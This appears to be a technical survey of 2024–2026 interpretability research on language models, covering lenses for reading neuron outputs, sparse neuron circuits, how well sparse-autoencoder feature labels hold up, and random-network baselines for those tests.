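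Finding texts that activate a neuron is easy, but interpreting the vector it adds, w, is harder because w is a list of thousands of numbers. An older method, the logit lens, scores w against the vectors that the model uses at its last step to choose a token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that this method assumes a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output, even though later layers may transform it.

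The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes those later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. It measures how a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t would change the final residual stream at the same token or a later one, t′. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian. Averaging it over many texts and pairs of tokens gives one matrix for each layer:

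J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t), over t ≤ t′

In this formula, h stands for the residual stream and L for the last layer. The lens then gives each token v in the vocabulary a score for the neuron's output vector:

score(v) = W_U[v] · (J_ℓ w)

W_U[v] is the vector the model uses to score v at its last step. The neuron tends to make the highest-scoring tokens more likely when its activation is positive. A negative activation reverses the ranking.

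*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses this method to examine a neuron at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The neuron adds "John" when a prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it seem an odd mixture of computer security and the New Testament, but its output is the same in both cases. An automatic description of when the neuron activates did not mention John.

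The J-lens reads one token at a time, though many concepts take several tokens to name (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In Claude Sonnet 4.5, its readings are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Readings from earlier layers are noisy, and those from later layers mostly reflect the output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average, and built an improved J++ lens that mostly discards them. Even a clean average describes only what a neuron tends to do, so finding out what it did on one prompt still requires an intervention.

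### How small neuron circuits can be

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons performed far worse than their transcoders. But they selected neurons by setting every activation below a threshold to zero, and a strongly active neuron may have little to do with the answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that Ameisen and colleagues never tested neurons with the gradient-based tracing they used for features.

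Arora and colleagues ran their own comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this preference in 300 pairs of sentences, kept only the top few, and set the rest to their average activation. They then measured what they call faithfulness on 40 new pairs:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

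Here m is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one, and "nothing" means every unit is set to its average. A value of 1 means the circuit preserves the model's whole preference for the right verb. They also removed the circuit and left everything else in place, to check that the preference disappeared.

Earlier studies used the output of the MLP layer as their neuron baseline. Each coordinate of that output, which is in the residual stream's coordinates, mixes contributions from all the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues think this is because the network applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status that output coordinates lack.

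They closed the remaining gap with a better estimate of each unit's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over steps between two inputs, and they found it noisy. Their alternative, RelP, holds the model's nonlinear parts fixed at their values on a given prompt. It then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the paired sentences by the gradient of m.

About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were then enough to control its choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. The SAEs in the comparison had dictionaries eight times as wide as the activations they described. They did no better, even though their reconstruction error could count as part of the circuit.

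This result removes one of the main reasons for preferring SAEs, the belief that only learned features give small circuits. But it doesn't show that each of the 200 neurons has a clear meaning, and agreement is a simple task. When Arora and colleagues traced a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they got 257 neurons and hand-picked 23 with descriptions that seemed meaningful.

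Arora and colleagues chose their tasks in advance. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead started by searching for groups of neurons. For each of 10 million prompts, they found the five most influential neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then used a clustering algorithm to group neurons that appeared together unusually often.

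One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after "an". Shilov and colleagues tested it using KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ, which is zero when they are identical. Removing the six neurons changed the predictions drastically, with a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. They then kept the six and removed all the other neurons in those layers, about 86,000, except four that are active on a large share of all prompts. The median divergence was only 0.053.

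They tested the other groups on new prompts in the same way. A group passed if removing it produced a divergence of at least 0.7, and keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same layers produced a divergence of at most 0.2. By this standard, small groups explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Small, reusable groups of neurons therefore exist, but this search didn't find one for most prompts.

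### Do neurons have one job?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) makes the boldest case for neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped discover some of the classic examples of polysemantic neurons. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

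Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting these activations makes its job broader, though still coherent.

The larger disagreement is about why one neuron responds to several things. Under superposition, the concepts that share a neuron can be unrelated. Cammarata proposes instead that a neuron gradually extends what it detects to related things, which he calls recursive generalization. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the combination arbitrary.

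Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer could be interpreted. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing its size or training data, and 99 to 100% of them became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but still didn't mix unrelated concepts. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for the hard-to-interpret neurons in that network, but the figures for language models come from less thorough audits.

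Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer of this model contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

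Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by which other components drove it and which used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used these descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a lenient test, because even a vague description of a neuron for Colorado would rule out most random text. In a harder test, the model had to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. After the researchers removed the neuron, putting the predicted values into the network repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

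Shone and Dunlap instead measured how often a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once, and found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The John neuron passes this test easily even though it responds to unrelated prompts, so the figure shows that a neuron's outputs are usually coherent, not that 99% of neurons respond to a single kind of input.

Other recent evidence is less favourable. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model designed to have few active neurons. A language model wrote a description of each neuron, then used it to sort texts that activated the neuron from texts that didn't. Accuracy was 0.866 for the sparse model, 43% higher than for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. The ordinary model therefore scored about 0.61, compared with 0.5 for guessing. GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the descriptions, was weak by 2026 standards, and this may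 explain part of the gap with Goodfire's results.

Two replies on the forum LessWrong raise further problems. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three model families that don't use mixture-of-experts layers.

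According to the reply, Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. If that expert's neurons are counted, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not the 7.8% their headline figure implies. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens. inneratom-ai hadn't yet checked whether this was also true of the model Goodfire used.

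The figure of 286,000 neurons per token is compatible with Arora and colleagues' 200, because choosing "are" over "is" is only a small part of what the model is doing at that point in the text, while keeping the whole prediction almost intact requires all of it. Even if every neuron had a clear job, a complete account of a single prediction would be far too long for anyone to read.

The other reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), asks which texts Goodfire used. Neurons may seem predictable on familiar text but behave less predictably on new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, or prompts designed to get around its safety training. Safety researchers often care most about such cases.

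On balance, the 2026 work shows that many neurons in current models are worth interpreting individually, which few researchers would have accepted in 2023. But there is still superposition in the residual stream. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons that all write into a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors must overlap even if each neuron has a clear function.

### Which unit for which claim

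| Unit | Cost | Error | Claim it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature | Training a dictionary for each place studied | Part of the activation stays unexplained | Information about a concept is present at this point |
| Per-layer transcoder feature | Training a dictionary for each MLP layer | Imitates the layer imperfectly | This layer responds to one pattern by adding another |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature | Training one large dictionary for the whole model | Imitates imperfectly and may merge or hide steps | These are the main steps on this prompt |
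| MLP neuron | No training, but many neurons to describe and group | No reconstruction error | This part of the original model contributes to the answer |

Neurons are the sensible place to start when the claim is about what an MLP layer computes. Researchers can use them immediately on any open model, and Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* has ready-made lenses for 36 models to help read the neurons' outputs. Neurons also make it easier to compare a model before and after further training, since a learned dictionary may no longer fit the changed model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

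SAEs can describe the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many layers and has no neurons. Transcoders are more useful for following a computation through many layers, usually with an attribution graph, because they reduce it to a manageable number of steps. Both methods add a second network, and researchers can mistake its errors for facts about the original model. Retraining the second network may also produce different features.

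Some groups of neurons represent a quantity that no single neuron represents. For example, describing each of the 512 neurons in the modular-addition network separately could still miss the angle they represent together.

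## Check that a feature tracks one concept across contexts

The features in a trained dictionary are numbered but not named, so researchers read texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "France". Reading only the texts that activate it most strongly is quickest, but this can make the feature look much more consistent than it is. If the strongest examples all happen to be about French wine, researchers can't tell from them whether the feature tracks France, wine or expensive things in general.

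A more careful procedure starts with examples that span the feature's activation range, from barely active to maximum. Researchers write a label that fits all of them, and a person or language model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The researchers then look for false alarms, where the feature is active without the concept, and misses, where the concept is present but the feature is inactive. False alarms are easier to find because they are all among the texts that activate the feature. To find misses, researchers have to search for the concept in texts that don't activate the feature.

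### Specificity, sensitivity and rare concepts

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, call a feature specific if the concept is usually present when the feature is active, and sensitive if the feature is usually active when the concept is present. In medicine, specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. When a concept is rare, as most are, a feature can be specific in the medical sense but not in the paper's, because it can be inactive on almost all text without the concept while most of the text that activates it still lacks the concept.

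Suppose a concept occurs on 1 token in 1,000, and a feature fires (becomes active) on 90% of those tokens and on only 0.1% of the others. In a million tokens, this gives:

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 900 | 100 |
| Concept absent | 999 | 998,001 |

The feature fires 1,899 times, and only 900 of those firings, about 47%, are correct. A doctor would say that its specificity is 99.9%. But tokens without the concept outnumber tokens with it by 999 to 1, so even a tiny rate of false alarms produces more wrong firings than right ones. In general:

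share of firings that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here p is how often the concept occurs, s is the feature's sensitivity and f is its false-alarm rate. This feature would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 for 90% of its firings to be correct.

### Arabic script and the Golden Gate Bridge

Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a one-layer transformer. One feature responded to Arabic script. A program can recognise Arabic characters, so they could check this feature on millions of tokens without reading them.

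Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The Arabic share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. Anyone who read only the strongest examples would have missed almost all of the activations on non-Arabic tokens.

The feature also missed some Arabic text. In a random sample, it did not fire on five instances of "al-", the Arabic for "the", and a second Arabic feature fired on those five instead. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the program's output was 0.74. Both kinds of error lower this figure.

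When a feature disagrees with the program used to test it, sometimes the program is wrong. To test a DNA feature, Bricken and colleagues used a program that looked for unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In all but two of the disagreements they examined, the text was DNA but contained something the program didn't allow for, such as a space. Researchers therefore need to read the disagreements before concluding that the feature is wrong.

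Few concepts can be identified by their alphabet, so checking a feature usually means judging whether the text matches its label. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations of Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature by how well the text matched the label. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

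"Scaling Monosemanticity" tested its Golden Gate Bridge feature in other languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in each. In every language tested, the feature had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though the SAE was trained only on text.

This is strong evidence that the feature doesn't depend on particular English words. It is weaker evidence of sensitivity in general, because the opening of an encyclopedia article mentions the bridge about as clearly as any text could. Templeton and colleagues say they found sensitivity hard to measure, partly because it is hard to produce an unbiased set of texts about a concept. They had also picked features with straightforward meanings.

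Their tests of another feature are a better example of how to narrow down a label. The feature fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in Python code. The label could have been "Python error", but the feature also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages. It could have been "typo", but the feature ignored typos in English prose and fired on code that divided by zero, which involves no misspelling. Each test changed one thing the first example had left open, and together the results suggest that the feature tracks errors in code.

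### Grammar in 23 languages

Grammar is a harder test than landmarks because languages mark the same concept in very different ways. English usually adds an "s" to make a plural, while Indonesian can repeat the noun, so that *lelaki* (man) becomes *lelaki-lelaki* (men). A model could learn a separate rule for each language or have one feature for plurals in general.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for features shared across languages in two models: Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. They used sentences in those 23 languages that were already labelled for number, gender, tense and other grammatical concepts. For each concept in each language, they trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the residual stream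 in the middle of the model. They also trained an SAE at the same layer, mostly on English text, and estimated how strongly each SAE feature influenced each classifier. They kept the 32 most influential features for each classifier.

These lists overlapped by up to 50% across languages for the same concept, whereas they would have little in common if the models handled each language separately. One feature was on the list for all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Brinkmann and colleagues also show a plural-noun feature that responded to examples such as "The teacher helped the students", the German "Die Frauen haben" and the Indonesian *lelaki-lelaki*.

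The features were also fairly specific. The feature lists for different concepts overlapped by only 13.9% on average. Singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6% of their features, which we'd expect because words such as the French *il* ("he") express both.

When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature on at least two languages' lists, the classifiers' average performance for Llama-3-8B fell to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

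This shows that the classifiers relied on shared features, but not that the model does, because the researchers added the classifiers. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier did not have a similar effect on the model's output. Swapping features between prompts, as Anthropic researchers did with antonyms in three languages, tests the model more directly.

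### Why features miss

A feature may fail to fire on some examples of a concept because it covers only part of that concept. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the same model. The smallest, with 512 features, had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One fired mainly on letters, another on digits, and the third on strings that decode into ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in a dictionary of about 1 million features, two in a dictionary of 4 million, and eleven in a dictionary of 34 million.

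When a concept is split across several features, each feature consistently misses certain kinds of examples. Someone who labelled the first of the three features "base64" would find that it kept missing digits. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) detect splitting by giving a classifier the single best feature for a concept, then the best two, and so on. For words beginning with L, the classifier improved sharply with a second feature, because one feature covered "l" and the other covered "L". Splitting does little harm if researchers find all the features, but if they find only one and remove it, they may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept.

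Feature absorption is harder to spot. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a simple classifier could identify its first letter from the same activation. A more specific feature, for the word "short", was active instead.

The sparsity penalty in SAE training is why a "starts with S" feature can stay inactive on the word "short". The word begins with S, so this feature and a "short" feature would normally both be active on it. If both have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, the penalty is α(1 + 1) = 2α. The SAE can lower the penalty by tilting the direction of the "short" feature halfway towards "starts with S" and keeping the S feature inactive on this word. The "short" feature alone, with strength √2, then reconstructs exactly the same activation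 for a penalty of about 1.41α.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this explanation using artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature occurred only with the first, the SAE's unit for the first feature did not activate whenever the second was present.

They then checked that the same thing happened in Gemma. The "short" feature pointed about a fifth as strongly in the "starts with S" direction as the main S feature did, but it was about five times as active on the word "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but removing it had no significant effect once they had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

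Researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. To detect it, they can look for words that a classifier labels correctly while all the features for the concept are inactive, then use ablation to see which other feature carries the information. Absorption matters for circuit tracing because it could also happen with facts. A Texas feature might be inactive on "Dallas" because the Dallas feature already includes the Texas direction, and the model would then seem to skip a step.

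Some concepts have no feature of their own. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest dictionary. The absence of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

### Scoring labels automatically

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers have one language model write the labels and another test them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compare several tests. In simulation, the method Cunningham and colleagues used, the testing model predicts the feature's activations from its label, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In detection, the testing model only judges whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it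 sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

These tests catch different faults. A label that names the right word but not the context in which the feature fires can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Both methods are also much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 70B as the scoring model, testing 100,000 features costs about $600 to $700 by either method and $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, with a correlation of 0.69, compared with about 0.6 for detection and simulation.

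The choice of passages matters as much as the test. Cunningham and colleagues scored each label on five strongly activating passages and five random ones. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes a test on the same passages that the labelling model had used to write the label, so it can't show whether the label works on others. Paulo and colleagues tested labels on new passages from every tenth of the activation range. Labels written from only the strongest examples were better at ruling out passages where the feature was inactive, but they worked less well on weaker activations, which a test using only the strongest examples would miss. Labels written from the whole range covered more cases but were sometimes too vague to be useful.

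Most tests also rarely detect misses, because they sample at random from the passages where the feature is inactive. In the rare-concept example, the feature is inactive on about 998,000 of every million tokens, and only 100 of those are misses. A random sample of 100 of these inactive tokens would have about a 1% chance of including a miss.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem with a test that doesn't need a label. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. Of 1,347 Gemma features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The new passages seem to have been a fair test, since human judges rated 79% of those that failed to activate a feature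 as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for a control group of real examples.

So about 6% of these well-labelled features had serious gaps. The share may be higher across the whole dictionary, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that needed a long context. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. Absorption would produce such a decline, but they did not test whether it was the cause.

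A low score can mislead too. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose label scored only 0.6 on detection because no simple description fitted the texts that activated it. Yet the feature clearly made the model more likely to output words connected with reputation.

Scores are also unstable. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, varied the texts, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the labels and the wording of the labels. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. On three of their four tests, including simulation and detection, the ten features that scored best on one random set of examples overlapped with the ten best on another no more than expected by chance. Detection was the most stable test. Fuzzing was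 the least reliable overall, and even rewording a label could change its fuzzing score considerably. Fuzzing may still agree well with human judges on average, as Paulo and colleagues found, but it is a poor basis for choosing individual features to study.

Some tests can even be passed without reading the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. For 500 features of GPT-2 Small, passages that did not activate the feature had 3.6 marks on average, while those that did had only 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. That rule was given the number of marks in the non-activating passages in advance, but a version without this information still reached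 90.2% on 500 other features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

This doesn't mean that the language models were counting marks. When Chen removed the difference in the number of marks and retested one model, its score hardly changed. Labels can also carry real information. In a simulation test on 49 features, with passages cut at random points, the correct labels gave an average correlation of 0.33 and shuffled labels gave 0.01. But a fuzzing score of 84% is poor evidence for a label if a rule that ignores the label does better. Chen recommends publishing each score with the best score such a rule can get on the same passages. Researchers also need a baseline from a network that has learned nothing, since dictionaries trained on networks with random weights can score nearly as well as those trained on real networks.

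## Compare with networks and dictionaries that learned nothing

If a feature is active on the word "papers" and almost nowhere else, its label will be accurate and will score well on new text. But an SAE could learn this feature from any network that turns "papers" into a consistent pattern of numbers, even one that has learned nothing about papers.

The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …* gives a less obvious example, in which a company trains a model on text without Wikipedia, and researchers then train an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE may well learn a feature for Wikipedia's citation format, because this helps it compress those activations. But the model's training data didn't contain that format, so nothing in training would have led the model to dedicate a direction to it, and the feature would describe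 the researchers' text more than the model.

Researchers can estimate how much of a result comes from the text or the method by repeating the analysis on a network or dictionary that has learned nothing. Some call this a dead-salmon test, after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed apparent activity in a dead salmon's brain.

### Transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced each weight matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings and the matrix that scores output tokens. They also used the weights that the Pythia models had before training.

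They needed a case in which labels should also fail, so they ran the trained model but gave it a new random vector each time a token appeared. The token "papers", for example, had a different vector at each appearance.

A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues scored the labels mainly by fuzzing. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the version with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reproduces, was also often similar for trained and randomised models. The label scores differed more between trained and randomised versions of the smallest models. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text didn't change the pattern.

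A random network can produce readable features because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose an input x is the sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z is a list of strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives:

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so the same few items are active and an SAE can still look for them. A transformer also has nonlinear steps, which this argument doesn't cover. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors through a small random MLP and found that the vectors became somewhat easier to describe with few features, but they leave open which effect matters more in full transformers.

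The features still differed: in the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, whereas in the randomised models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. For example, one version of Pythia-6.9B with random layers had a feature for "small" at layer 12 and one for "tasks" at layer 24. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

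In a LessWrong discussion of the result, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE …*, one researcher argued that the scores were similar because single-token features are the easiest kind to label. The researcher added that Bricken and colleagues had tried a random one-layer transformer in 2023. They found many features for single tokens such as "span" and "nature", and couldn't make much sense of the others. Averaging label scores over all features hides this difference, so comparing only features that are active on many different tokens would be more informative.

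If SAEs score as well on a randomly initialized network as on a trained one, the test is probably too easy. The SAEs may still have learned a lot from the trained network, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

A harder test measures the connections between features. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained one SAE on the input to an MLP layer of Pythia-410M and another on its output. With 32 features active in each SAE, each token has 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible connections. They measured each connection's strength by how much a small change in the input feature would change the output feature.

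The trained model had fewer strong connections than a randomised one. The difference was fairly small with ordinary SAEs, but it grew when Farnik and colleagues penalised strong connections while training the SAEs. They applied the same penalty to the SAEs for the randomised model, so the penalty alone can't explain the difference. Label scores for the two kinds of SAE were about the same. The experiment covers only one MLP layer at a time, but it is good evidence that measures of circuits can detect learning that label scores miss.

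### Dictionaries frozen at random values

Researchers can also keep the trained model and prevent part of the SAE from learning. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 features. They compared fully trained SAEs with these versions:

- In the frozen decoder, each feature has a fixed random direction. The SAE learns only when to activate it and how strongly.
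- In the frozen encoder, each feature responds to a fixed random pattern. The SAE learns the activation threshold and what the feature adds to the reconstruction.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

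The frozen versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, measured by detection, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. For probing, which measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as the language of a text, the frozen versions scored 0.69 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.72.

For causal editing, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. In this test, researchers might copy selected feature values from "Tokyo" into "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

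These headline figures don't all come from the same frozen version. For one common SAE design, BatchTopK, the full results were:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Every frozen dictionary fell well short of the trained SAEs on at least one measure. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on two SAE designs at two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each version had only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good. The claim that the baselines "match"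 trained SAEs is therefore too strong, although many of the gaps are uncomfortably small.

The soft-frozen decoder, which did best on causal editing, can also learn more than its name suggests. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is almost at right angles to any particular feature direction f. Training can move r to:

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This direction satisfies the rule because its cosine similarity with r is 0.8, but its similarity with f is now about 0.6. The encoder is also free to learn, and it determines when a feature is active and therefore how well a label fits. However, when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity with r to 0.95, which allows a similarity with f of only about 0.31, causal editing still scored 0.681.

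The causal editing test would give an edit that changes nothing a score of about 0.5, because none of the intended facts would change and all the others would stay the same. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance but still scored 0.485, and the fully trained dictionary scored 0.527. The similar scores at that layer show mainly that the edits hardly worked with either dictionary.

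Korznikov and colleagues rightly present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a judgment on SAEs. The probing result is the most worrying for anyone who searches a large dictionary for a France feature, because the best of tens of thousands of features may identify the concept fairly well even if its direction is random.

### Recovering planted features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from features they had chosen. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. They gave every SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. They counted a feature as recovered if some direction in the SAE's dictionary had a cosine similarity of more than 0.8 with it.

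When all the planted features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the planted features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for every activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions.

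In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the features they recovered were almost all among the most common. TopK recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features that produced them.

On real activations, frozen TopK dictionaries remained competitive with trained ones. This doesn't establish that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the simplified data, as Korznikov and colleagues conclude, because they had just argued that tests on real activations can't show whether an SAE has found the true features. TopK also did best on *SynthSAEBench*, where the planted features are correlated and hierarchical. With 20 active features, the average similarity between a planted feature and its closest match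 was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other designs. It is still unknown whether this advantage carries over to language models.

### Training again from another seed

An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If the model has one natural set of features and the SAE finds it, changing the seed should give the same features in a different order.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

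Only 30% of features were shared between dictionaries of about 131,000 features for an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B. For Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 33,000 features, 42% were shared. Even when nine Pythia dictionaries were compared, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. More training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10, and was labeled as responding to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

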